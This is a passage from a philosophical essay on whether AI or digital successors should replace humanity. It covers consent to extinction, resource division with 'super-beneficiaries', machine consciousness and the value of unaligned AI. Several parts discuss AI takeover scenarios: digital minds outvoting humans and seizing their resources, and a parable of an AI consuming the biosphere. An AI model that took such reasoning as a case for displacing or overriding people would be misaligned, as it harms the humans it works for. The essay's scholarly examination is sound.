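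Governments have used a similar argument about land. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that peoples who lived by hunting took up more territory than they needed, so they had no reason to complain if more industrious nations settled on part of it. Few people now think that farming land more productively entitles you to take it from those who live there. Shiller, who rejects force, could agree, but then his case depends on people's willingness to leave.

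### Who could consent

Nobody has the authority to agree to extinction on behalf of humanity, and a referendum wouldn't provide it. If 99 per cent of eight billion people voted to let the species end, 80 million would have voted against. The majority could choose not to have children themselves, but they couldn't waive anyone else's right to have them.

People could consent one at a time by choosing not to have children, but then a very small minority could prevent extinction. Estimates of the smallest self-sustaining population range from about 150 to 40,000 people, and even 40,000 is only one person in every 200,000. If humanity dwindled over 33 generations, each generation would also have to choose again, because parents can't consent for their children.

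A successionist may reply that nobody needs to consent to extinction itself. A village can die out because its young people move to the city, and they don't need the village's permission to go. If every person is free to remain childless, perhaps humanity is free to end. Such an ending seems to wrong nobody, but we would have to be sure that the choices were free. Shiller wants to move resources from humans to artificial creatures, and Balistreri imagines governments giving tax breaks to citizens who raise machines. If land and housing went to the machines, couples might remain childless because they couldn't afford a child, and they would hardly have consented to that even though nobody forced them.

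### When extinction leaves successors behind

Émile Torres has sorted views about human extinction into three groups. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) starts by separating Going Extinct, the process by which humans disappear, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. An example from Parfit illustrates the difference. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second prevents all future generations. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years.

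On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction can be bad only because of how it happens. A war that killed everyone would get worse with each death, but the last death would be no worse for completing the extinction. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what is lost afterwards, such as future happiness or art and science. Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

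Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's account of what makes extinction wrong belongs with the equivalence views. She applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them or to others like them. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, destroy civilisation and rational life, cause pain or early death, and traumatise those who knew it was coming. Only the pain, early death and trauma give anyone grounds to object, since people who never exist can't reject a principle and civilisation isn't a person. So on her account, extinction would not be wrong if it involved no unwilling sacrifice by living people.

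Successors make little difference on an equivalence view. If they murder eight billion people, the murders are just as wrong however well the successors live afterwards. The forum post *unpicking extinction* says it is hard to think of anyone who would murder you as a worthy successor. If humans die out peacefully and by choice, nobody has done wrong, whether or not successors remain. At most, successors could make the process easier by keeping the last humans company. An equivalence view therefore permits the peaceful version of Shiller's proposal, but it doesn't support his claim that replacing ourselves would be good.

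Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualism and Frick's theory can both include people who may never exist, because neither theory rules out a claim to come into existence. If they are right, these possible people could object to extinction. But this may not help humanity, because unbuilt successors might have the same claim as the human children they would replace.

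For people who believe in a further loss, whether successors could make up for it depends on what they think would be lost. Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists have recently argued that our reasons to prevent extinction come from humanity's final value as well as from the welfare of future lives. If only welfare mattered, happy successors could make up for the loss, and if they were happier than we are, our extinction might even be an improvement. Someone who thinks humanity matters for its own sake would still see a loss, however happy the successors were.

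Broad definitions of "humanity" can hide this disagreement. Finneron-Burns quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord's remark that his use of the word should include any new moral agents we give rise to. If we built intelligent machines that were moral agents and they outlived us, humanity in either sense would not have ended. Torres warns that two people who say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite things, one to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other to replace it.

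Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so she thinks it could end even if our species survived. She gives the example of a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, leaving humans alive but without language, art or science. She thinks humanity would also end if machines replaced us, even if they did everything we can do. She appeals to Bernard Williams's idea that our own kind matters to us, and concludes that human extinction would be no better if intelligent life continued without us.

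This goes too far if the machines could be happy, since their happiness would surely count for something even if it didn't compensate for losing us. But her definition doesn't conflict with her contractualism. If people freely chose to make way for machines, humanity would end and nobody would have wronged anyone.

Torres classifies the replacement of our species by posthumans or AIs as pro-extinctionism and cites Shiller's paper. The label fits, since Shiller does recommend our extinction, but other pro-extinctionists would not necessarily want us replaced. David Benatar, the best known of them, thinks that coming into existence harms anyone whose life contains any pain, even a single pinprick. He would have the same objection to building successors who could suffer as he has to having babies. People who want humans gone for the sake of the rainforests would first need to know how the successors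 would treat the forests.

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, complains that Torres doesn't explain why these three positions are the main ones, and that Torres associates opponents with eugenics instead of answering them. Torres's targets included an article by Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza. They considered only a case in which extinction is imminent and unavoidable, and argued that it would then be better to leave behind artificial successors who carried on some of what is valuable in us than to do nothing. A person can accept that argument and still refuse to hasten extinction at all.

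## Dividing resources between humans and successors

Step 7 of the argument is that resources are limited, so bringing about something more valuable means replacing humans. But scarcity alone doesn't require replacement, because humans and successors could each get a share. To justify replacement, a successionist must show that successors would always make better use of additional resources than humans would, however much the successors already had.

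### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more happiness from any sacrifice people make for it than they lose. If an apple gives a person 1 unit of pleasure and gives the monster 100, and the monster never gets full, a utilitarian should give it every apple. Nozick found it unacceptable that we should "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", and took this as an objection to utilitarianism.

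Derek Parfit replied that we can't really imagine the monster, because its life would have to be millions of times better than the best human life. So we may not learn much from our reaction to the story. But he thought a large enough population could produce the same result, and we can easily imagine one a million times bigger than ours.

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell instead supposes that the monster is in agony far worse than any human has felt, and that small sacrifices by us would bring it great relief. Making those sacrifices seems right. In *Num Nums* (2021), a blog post about the paper, Chappell explains the difference from Nozick's case by prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This explanation is plausible but only partly answers Nozick. Prioritarians give less weight to benefits for a happy monster, but those benefits could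 still outweigh ours if the monster gained enough from each apple.

### Super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) say that digital minds could make something like the utility monster real. They find the word "monster" insulting and prefer "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Such a being need not have a higher moral status than a person.

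"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways a digital mind might benefit more than a human from the same resources. For example, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might also live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than we do. Boredom and satiety limit human pleasures, and evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as our worst agonies.

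If well-being is getting what you want, a designer could even create minds that want only something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. It is hard to believe that we should give up anything for such a mind, so this example may be evidence against that theory of well-being. But Shulman and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on one theory. Digital minds might also have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements than we do. And it would be a coincidence if brains of exactly human size produced the most well-being for the resources they use.

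Another of the nine ways is fast reproduction, since anyone with enough hardware can copy a program. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses one being who outweighs a human with many beings who do so together. The objection is fair, because a crowd of ordinary people isn't a utility monster. But it matters less for step 7, since the same resources would produce more well-being in either case.

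Experts seem to think a large population of digital minds is more likely than individual minds with vastly more capacity for well-being than a human, at least in the near term. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, asking them to assume that the first conscious AI system arrives by 2040. The median forecast was that within five years of that arrival, these systems' combined capacity for well-being could match that of a billion humans. Respondents also estimated how much of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to individuals with over 1,000 times a human's capacity. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent. Some doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. The sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously, so these figures are only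 a rough guide.

### Hong's chain of swaps

In *Group prioritarianism*, the philosopher Frank Hong (2024) wants humanity to survive, but he first shows that this is hard to defend if only well-being makes outcomes good. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, or "supers", each with 100 times as much well-being. Under a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, a population is better if it has ten such supers in place of one happy human.

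Suppose a future population would contain 100 happy humans. By this principle, swapping one of them for ten supers makes the result better, and so does each further swap. After 100 swaps there are 1,000 supers and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, the last must be better than all the others, including every mixture of humans and supers.

Nobody dies in these swaps, because the choice is between populations that might exist in the future, as in Parfit's example of the country that uses up its natural resources.

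The proof is valid, so anyone who wants humans in the best possible future has to reject the principle. The most popular theories accept it. If a happy human has a well-being of 1 and a super has 100, they give these scores:

| Theory | 100 humans | After one swap | 1,000 supers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average well-being | 1 | about 10.1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |

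A prioritarian gives less weight to each further unit of a person's well-being, for example by taking the square root. The human's well-being of 1 then still counts as 1, while each super's well-being of 100 counts as 10, so the ten supers together count as 100. The discount reduces the gain from replacing the human from a thousandfold to a hundredfold, which is still a large improvement. Even if well-being above the human level counted for nothing, replacing one human with ten supers would raise the score from 1 to 10.

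Prioritarianism protects the worst-off when everyone will exist anyway. If a successor is created in place of a human, the human is never born, rather than left with a smaller share, so there is no badly-off person to prioritize.

Critical-level utilitarians think a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold. In this example, they could reject the swap only if that threshold were above 111. But then even the supers' lives would make the world worse, and it would be best if nobody existed.

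### What person-affecting views cost

On a strong person-affecting view, one world is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. Hong finds that, of the familiar theories, only views of this kind reject the swap. The swap makes nobody better off, since the supers wouldn't otherwise have existed. On weak person-affecting views, effects on particular people are important but aren't all that matters, so the swap can still be an improvement overall.

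On the strong view, the two worlds are incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good and one of the supers then became happier, the happier world would be better than the original one with only humans, yet better for nobody who existed in the original, which the view rules out. Because the worlds are incomparable, the view never implies that a world without humans would be worse, and it gives us no reason to have a human child instead of creating a super.

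On the strong view, it also wouldn't be better if the country in Parfit's example conserved its resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict view of this kind gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they think most people would therefore reject it.

Ralf Bader defends a related view that we can compare two populations only if they have the same number of people. This blocks Hong's swap, which replaces one human with ten supers. But it seems to allow swapping one human for one super, which is enough to restart the chain.

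Even the strong view protects humans only until supers exist. Once they do, giving them resources would benefit somebody, so a simple utilitarian would again give them everything.

### Group prioritarianism

Hong proposes a theory that still counts only well-being but ranks a world without humans below a mixed one. He applies the prioritarian discount to groups instead of individuals. Suppose a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve 500, but many people would choose the reserve. Hong suggests they want to be fair to a group that has very little, though they may care about biodiversity for its own sake.

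For humans and supers, his formula is:

*O* = *g*(*w*ₛ) + *g*(*w*ₕ)

Here *O* is the overall goodness of the world, *w*ₛ is the supers' total well-being and *w*ₕ is the humans'. The function *g* rises more and more slowly, so the more well-being a group has, the less an extra unit adds to *O*.

Let humans receive *x* per cent of all resources and supers *y* per cent. Each per cent gives humans 1 unit of well-being, or supers 1,000 units. If *g* is the square root, we need the largest value of √(1000*y*) + √*x*, where *x* + *y* = 100. At the best split, a tiny amount of resources must add the same goodness whichever group gets it:

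√1000 / (2√*y*) = 1 / (2√*x*)

This gives *y* = 1000*x*. Humans therefore get 100/1001, or about 0.1 per cent, and supers get the other 99.9 per cent.

The best mix scores about 316.39 and a world without humans scores 316.23, so keeping humans improves the outcome by only 0.05 per cent. If protecting the human share wasted another 0.1 per cent of all resources, the advantage would disappear.

The result depends heavily on *g*. A fourth root would leave humans about 9 per cent of the resources. With a natural logarithm, the split would be exactly 50/50, because ln(1000*y*) equals ln 1000 + ln *y*, so the supers' greater efficiency only adds a constant. Hong uses the square root for simplicity and gives no other reason to prefer it.

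Since the logarithm falls to minus infinity at zero, it also makes a world without humans infinitely bad. This gives human survival too much weight, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would outweigh every ordinary good and evil. The same formula implies that it would be infinitely bad never to build any supers.

Hong can avoid that last result because he treats worlds with different groups as incomparable. He adds this rule to deal with another problem. Suppose a government slightly oppresses bald people, which splits a population with 1,000 units of well-being into two groups with almost 500 each. Adding the square roots of the groups' well-being would raise the score from about 31.6 to nearly 44.7, although nobody had gained anything. Hong admits that under his rule, the oppression makes the world neither better nor worse.

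The rule gives us no reason to create supers and no reason not to. Once they exist, a world that keeps some humans is better than one that doesn't. But on the square-root version, we would have to give them 99.9 per cent of all resources, which is a good reason for humans to hesitate before building them.

### Which groups, and whose past

Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each person counts as a separate group, and something like the total view if everyone belongs to one group. Both views allow the swap, so the defence of humanity depends on how we draw the groups. Hong suggests counting groups that help to explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from supers but wouldn't separate people by how many hairs they have. He adds that we should decide which groups matter partly by asking which ways of sharing resources seem right. This method is reasonable,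 but it makes the theory less persuasive to successionists, because reserving a share for humans doesn't seem right to them.

There might also be many kinds of successor. If the value each group gets from resources is logarithmic, every group gets an equal share, so humans and 99 kinds of digital mind would get 1 per cent each.

If people can move between groups, Hong's theory can also count a change as an improvement even though it makes everyone worse off. Suppose two people with uploaded minds have 50 units each and one person with a human body has 4, so the score is √100 + √4, or 12. One of the uploaded people then moves back into a human body, and all three lose a unit. The score rises to √49 + √52, or about 14.2. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) find the same flaw in a theory that adds up the average well-being of each generation. They trace it to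 treating groups, rather than the individuals in them, as what fundamentally matters.

The past matters in Hong's theory too. To decide whether to give a chocolate bar to Asim, who is Egyptian, or Brandon, who isn't, we might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Hong accepts this because he thinks a history of oppression can justify reparations after the oppression has ended. But it may weaken humanity's claim to a future, and more so the happier our past has been. If the good lives that humans have already had count towards their total, that total isn't zero even if no more humans are born, so the logarithm no longer makes our extinction infinitely bad.

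Hong worries most about a case in which a few extremely rich royals live beside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the well-being of everyone in that population or add one royal with a merely decent life. If *g* flattens quickly enough, we should add the royal. The square root and the logarithm don't flatten quite that quickly, but the logarithm comes close. If the royals have 1,000 units of well-being in total and the masses have a billion, the logarithm implies that adding a royal with 10 units does more good than giving the masses 9 million more units.

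In reply, Hong suggests measuring a group's well-being in a way that gives less weight to numbers. He also considers accepting the result. A theory that always favoured the larger group might require us to give everything to insects, which vastly outnumber us, while one that always favoured the best-off would require us to give everything to the supers. Humans are in between, and they need a theory that avoids both outcomes.

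### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar split without a new theory of value. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a mixed policy that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. The mixed policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, measured by total well-being. They think it may also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. Shiller similarly remarks that we could keep a token number of humans.

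The policy works only if there is far more to share than there is now. On Earth, 0.01 per cent of the land is about the size of Northern Ireland, too little to feed eight billion people. But Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If successors could collect the rest, 0.01 per cent of it would be about 200,000 times the energy Earth receives today.

With that much available, both sides have good reason to compromise. Someone who cares only about total well-being should accept the mixed policy unless they are more than about 99.99 per cent sure of getting everything for the super-beneficiaries. Someone who cares only about humans should accept it unless they are more than 90 per cent sure of keeping everything. The policy also makes sense for people who don't know which moral theory is right.

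Bostrom had made a similar proposal in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and almost everything else devoted to pleasure. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected that a small fraction of the universe is still an enormous amount. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Similarly, a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are unharmed. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

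The mixed policy is a compromise between people who disagree about morality. He is right that a strict utilitarian who could have everything should not settle for less, but the utilitarian may not be able to get everything without a fight. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend a similar division, which would preserve the Earth and its surroundings and use the rest of the cosmos to produce as much value as possible. They argue that it could prevent a war over whether to build the technology for doing this. It would also preserve life on Earth if an AI misunderstood its instructions and filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, provided the AI respected the boundary.

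### When growth brings scarcity back

The mixed policy removes the conflict only while both populations can live within their shares. Digital minds could multiply much faster than people, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition among them could push wages down to the cost of running a computer, which may be too little to keep a human alive. A universal basic income might not help. If every mind received the same amount, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs. If the state spent the money wherever it sustained the most life, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human.

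Elections raise the same problem. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. They could then vote to take humans' share of resources.

Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair because we would accept similar limits on ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration births or require parents to show that they could support their children. Someone who made copies of herself might have to share her one vote with them. These limits would apply to both humans and digital minds, so they don't assume that humans have a higher moral status.

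Without such limits, taking the human share would hardly help the successors, although a desperate population might do it anyway. If their numbers doubled every year until they filled their 99.99 per cent, the remaining 0.01 per cent would give them room for about another hour and a quarter of growth.

Somebody would therefore have to enforce the division long after humans had become the weaker side. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They compare this with the way societies protect elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family at considerable expense. Designing minds to agree with us sounds like manipulation, and many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to do this to their children. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their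 children's genes to chance. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't remove the worry, since programmers could use the same argument to justify creating willing servants.

The successors may have their own reasons to respect the division. Baum and Owe point out that minds spreading through the cosmos might learn how to build something even better, and would then have to ask whether it should replace them. If they had taken everything from humans because they could make better use of it, they would find it hard to object if something better did the same to them.

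## Whether the successors we could build would have the value

Step 5 of the argument requires only that something better than humans is possible. But engineers would have to build our successors, and what they build might be nothing like the best possible beings. Someone who accepts every premise so far could still hand the world to machines with nothing of value in them.

### Alexander's conditions

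Scott Alexander expects the future to fall somewhere between a galaxy of friendly robots and a galaxy of paperclips. In *Should The Future Be Human?* he lists conditions that would make him more comfortable with AI successors. None of them requires the successors to be smarter than we are, whereas Dan Faggella's definition of a worthy successor begins with capability.

Alexander wants our successors to be conscious. He thinks it would be a loss, perhaps a total one, if consciousness vanished from the universe forever. With luck, anything intelligent enough to outcompete us will be conscious too. But it may be that only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness, and that our successors could function without them. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

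He would also prefer successors who were separate individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot already run at once, but he isn't sure whether a large group working together would resemble a nation or a hive mind. Friendship and argument need at least two minds, so a hive mind would lack some of what we value, though its experiences might still be worth having.

Alexander's last condition is that our successors care about art, science and philosophy. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics, because that would help it make them, but it would have no use for music. Alexander suspects that people make art largely to impress one another and that our love of music is a by-product of how the brain works. If so, optimising an AI for a single goal might remove both.

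Consciousness seems the most important of the three, because concerts that nobody could hear would be worth very little. Happy beings without music would be missing something, but their lives would still have much of the value.

Even successors who met all three conditions might not be entitled to replace us. Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they have far more advanced technology than ours. He bets that even Larry Page would want humans to win, and he attributes this to our rights to life, liberty and property.

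### Whether machines could be conscious

Many experts think a conscious machine is possible. In Caviola and Saad's survey, which probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously, the median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that computers could in principle have experiences. The median estimate of the chance that such a computer will exist was 20 per cent by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2100.

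The case for machine consciousness usually rests on functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. In "Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems" (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose looking for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Engineers could build a system that broadcasts information in this way. In a 2023 report, Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features.

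The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees in "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism" (2025). He argues that we can't separate what a brain does from what it is made of as neatly as we separate software from hardware. Neurons are cells that have to keep themselves alive, and Seth thinks consciousness may depend on life. He also warns that we readily see consciousness in anything that talks, because in humans language and consciousness go together.

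If Seth is right, even a perfect computer simulation of a brain might feel nothing. The philosopher John Searle pointed out decades ago that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Functionalists can answer that a simulated calculator does add. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, and nobody has found a way to settle the question.

Evolution provides some evidence that consciousness is not a rare accident. Matthew Barnett points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that octopuses, like humans, are probably conscious. Our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness may have arisen separately in two very different brains. But octopuses and humans are both alive and both have neurons, so this doesn't count against Seth's view.

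Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, concludes in "Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness" (2025) that we don't have enough evidence to say whether a machine could be conscious. What we know about consciousness comes from humans and other animals, and we can't tell which of their features a machine would need to be conscious. He thinks we may not find out for a very long time.

Asking an AI about itself is unlikely to show whether it is conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed a test in which an AI is asked, for example, whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self, and is given ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies to discuss. Lavazza and Vilaça observe that advanced language models could easily pass. These models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about souls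 and reincarnation, so a good answer may only show that they have learned how people talk about such things.

A successionist would have to show that the successors would be conscious and that their lives would be good, because a conscious machine could be miserable.

### Heirs for an uninhabitable Earth

Lavazza and Vilaça think successors might be worth building even if they were not conscious. They imagine that climate change or incurable viruses are slowly making the Earth uninhabitable and that nobody can move to another planet. In that case, they would make humanoid robots our heirs.

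Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which the mother of a seriously ill girl, Josie, wants Josie's robot companion, Klara, to learn to imitate Josie perfectly in case the girl dies. Some robots could similarly learn the voices, memories, tastes and affections of particular people. Others would start with typical human traits rather than copy anyone in particular.

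Choosing whom to copy would be difficult. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young, exclude criminals or choose people who have had the richest experiences. They doubt that humanity would agree in time, so they suggest letting a machine learning system choose, perhaps after a democratic vote to approve this. But someone would still have to give the system a goal, and people disagree about what that goal should be. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves wonder whether a population of kind and submissive Klaras would make the best society.

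They argue that unconscious robots would have a value somewhere between instrumental and intrinsic. The robots could preserve human knowledge and act morally, at least in their outward behaviour, as Klara does when she gives up part of herself for Josie's sake. They might also restart life from simple chemicals and guide its evolution until conscious beings existed again. This last possibility could be extremely valuable, but its value is instrumental, like that of a seed bank, which can save a country from famine without itself benefiting.

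The bioethicist Walter Glannon, commenting on the proposal, questioned whether creating such beings would produce any value and whether they would be categorically different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça's reply, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), cites an experiment in which GPT-4 took a personality test and played games that measure trust, fairness and cooperation. Its behaviour closely resembled that of people sampled at random from dozens of countries. This is weak evidence that the robots would share what makes us valuable, since an actor can behave exactly like a grieving widow without having lost anyone.

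Glannon also asked whether machines that couldn't do wrong would be superior to humans, who are free to fail. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that their robots wouldn't be infallible. The robots would start without some of our selfishness and aggression, but they would need freedom to adapt to a world where humans could no longer live, and nobody can predict how they would turn out.

A second critic, Erler (2024), argues in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that we might do better to put the effort into preventing extinction. The robots may also be no help against one of the main threats, since a hostile superintelligence bent on destroying us could destroy them too. If we had a friendly AI strong enough to protect the robots, it could presumably protect us.

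Erler's more serious doubt is whether the robots' existence would be worth much. He grants that if being the same person is a matter of having connected memories, beliefs and desires, and a machine can have those without experience, you might survive as an unconscious robot copy. But he thinks very few people would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also doubts that a world full of such machines would have much value.

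Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that we can try to prevent extinction while also preparing heirs in case prevention fails. They also suggest hybrid successors that combine computers with lab-grown human brain tissue and might be more likely to be conscious than computers alone. Such hybrids would also partly meet Seth's objection, since part of them would be alive.

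The comparison with insurance is fair, but successors are only worth building as insurance against our extinction if they would have something we value, so Erler's doubt about unconscious heirs remains. Even if they would, that wouldn't be a reason to bring about our extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça agree, and say that they don't want to hasten it.

### Whether good values come by default

Conscious successors might still do terrible or pointless things with the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come reliably and in detail from human morality.

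He would welcome strange beings with pleasures and life stories that we could never understand. But he claims that human values have many parts, and that losing just one could ruin everything. A mind with all our values except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. One that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. And one that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

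Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could use only its own values to judge whether it was wasting its time. Humans get bored because evolution happened to give us a desire for novelty for its own sake. Another mind might explore only for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best option it had found forever.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that most possible minds don't share our wish for a universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, so an AI may not be as broad-minded as many people hope. We might appreciate an alien mind's strange goals even if it had no interest in ours. People who want a diverse future therefore can't hand control to just any mind, because it might prevent all the others from existing.

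Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an engineer feels reassured because an AI's values will probably be complex. The AI then burns every human and the whole biosphere for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform to satisfy drives left over from its training. No two shows are quite alike, but the AI has no feelings and has created no one who does.

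Barnett thinks these fears rely too much on the picture of an AI with random goals. He offers two main reasons to expect some value from unaligned AIs, meaning those that don't share human preferences.

A strange goal can still bring satisfaction. A conscious paperclip maker might enjoy making paperclips. Barnett compares this to a person's desire for a luxury watch, which doesn't seem any nobler, though satisfying it can improve the person's life. Yudkowsky would presumably find a galaxy of contented paperclip makers dull and repetitive. The two disagree about what is good as well as what AIs will be like. If pleasure or satisfied desire is all that matters, far more possible successors would have value than if variety, friendship and real achievement matter too.

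His other reason is that developers train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. Barnett expects AIs to form preferences that resemble ours, though not exactly. This is a good objection to *Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky wrote long before today's language models. But an AI could learn our concepts without sharing our preferences, as Barnett accepts. Even a close resemblance might not be enough if Yudkowsky is right that losing one value can spoil all the others.

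Barnett adds that humans might not fill the universe with happy beings either. Few people want to create new conscious beings for their own sake, and we create most of the animals in our care to eat them. He expects that people with obedient AIs would mainly use them to get richer, so that whether those AIs were conscious would depend on whether conscious or non-conscious ones were cheaper to run. He concludes that, for someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, making AIs share our preferences might be good, bad or roughly neutral.

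That is a useful warning against assuming that a human future would be wonderful. But it leaves us very unsure which future would be better, which is a poor basis for replacing anyone. Barnett himself thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive at the time would die.

### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asks which unaligned AIs, if any, we should be content to leave in charge. In a passage Barnett quotes, he says people who sympathise with all AIs tend to think of them as our children. He finds it "just as realistic" to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

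Christiano also separates whether an AI deserves kindness from whether we should be happy with what it does. A tyrant can suffer, and it would be wrong to torture him, but that doesn't make him a good ruler. Confusing the two questions could become dangerous if companies learned to build AIs that were extremely good at winning our sympathy.

He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if we should prefer to hand it the world rather than take a gamble with a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what we want. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the successor's future would have to be at least 90 per cent as good as the aligned one.

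Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would meet this standard. His example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation, much as ours evolved on Earth, and that passes tests of how it treats others. He thinks that if we would want aliens in our position to give us a chance, we may have reason to give the simulated civilisation one. He admits that the idea sounds insane and would be a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. When pressed for a number, he guessed that unaligned AI might preserve about a quarter of the value we would otherwise lose by building it, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

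Even so, he would much rather build an aligned AI. If we do, we can keep thinking about what kind of future we want and still hand over the world later. If we hand it over first, we probably can't get it back.

### Replacing now or waiting

An invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that a future with humans in charge is worth 1. A future with successors in charge is worth 10 if they turn out well, which has probability *p*, and 0 if they don't. We can replace ourselves now, or wait until we know whether they would turn out well. Waiting reduces the value of whichever future we then choose by a fraction *c*.

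Replacing ourselves now has an expected value of 10*p*. If we wait, we get successors worth 10 when they are good and keep the human future worth 1 when they aren't, so the expected value is:

(1 − *c*)(10*p* + 1 − *p*) = (1 − *c*)(9*p* + 1)

Replacing now is better only if *c* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(9*p* + 1).

| Chance that successors are good | Replacing now | Waiting, before its cost | Replacing now wins if waiting costs more than |
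|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.9 | about 47% |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5 | about 9% |
| 90% | 9 | 9.1 | about 1% |

Leaving aside what we would lose by the delay, the expected gain from waiting to check whether the successors have value is 1 − *p*. This is the chance that they are worthless multiplied by the value of the human future we would save, which is set at 1. The gain shrinks as we become more confident in the successors.

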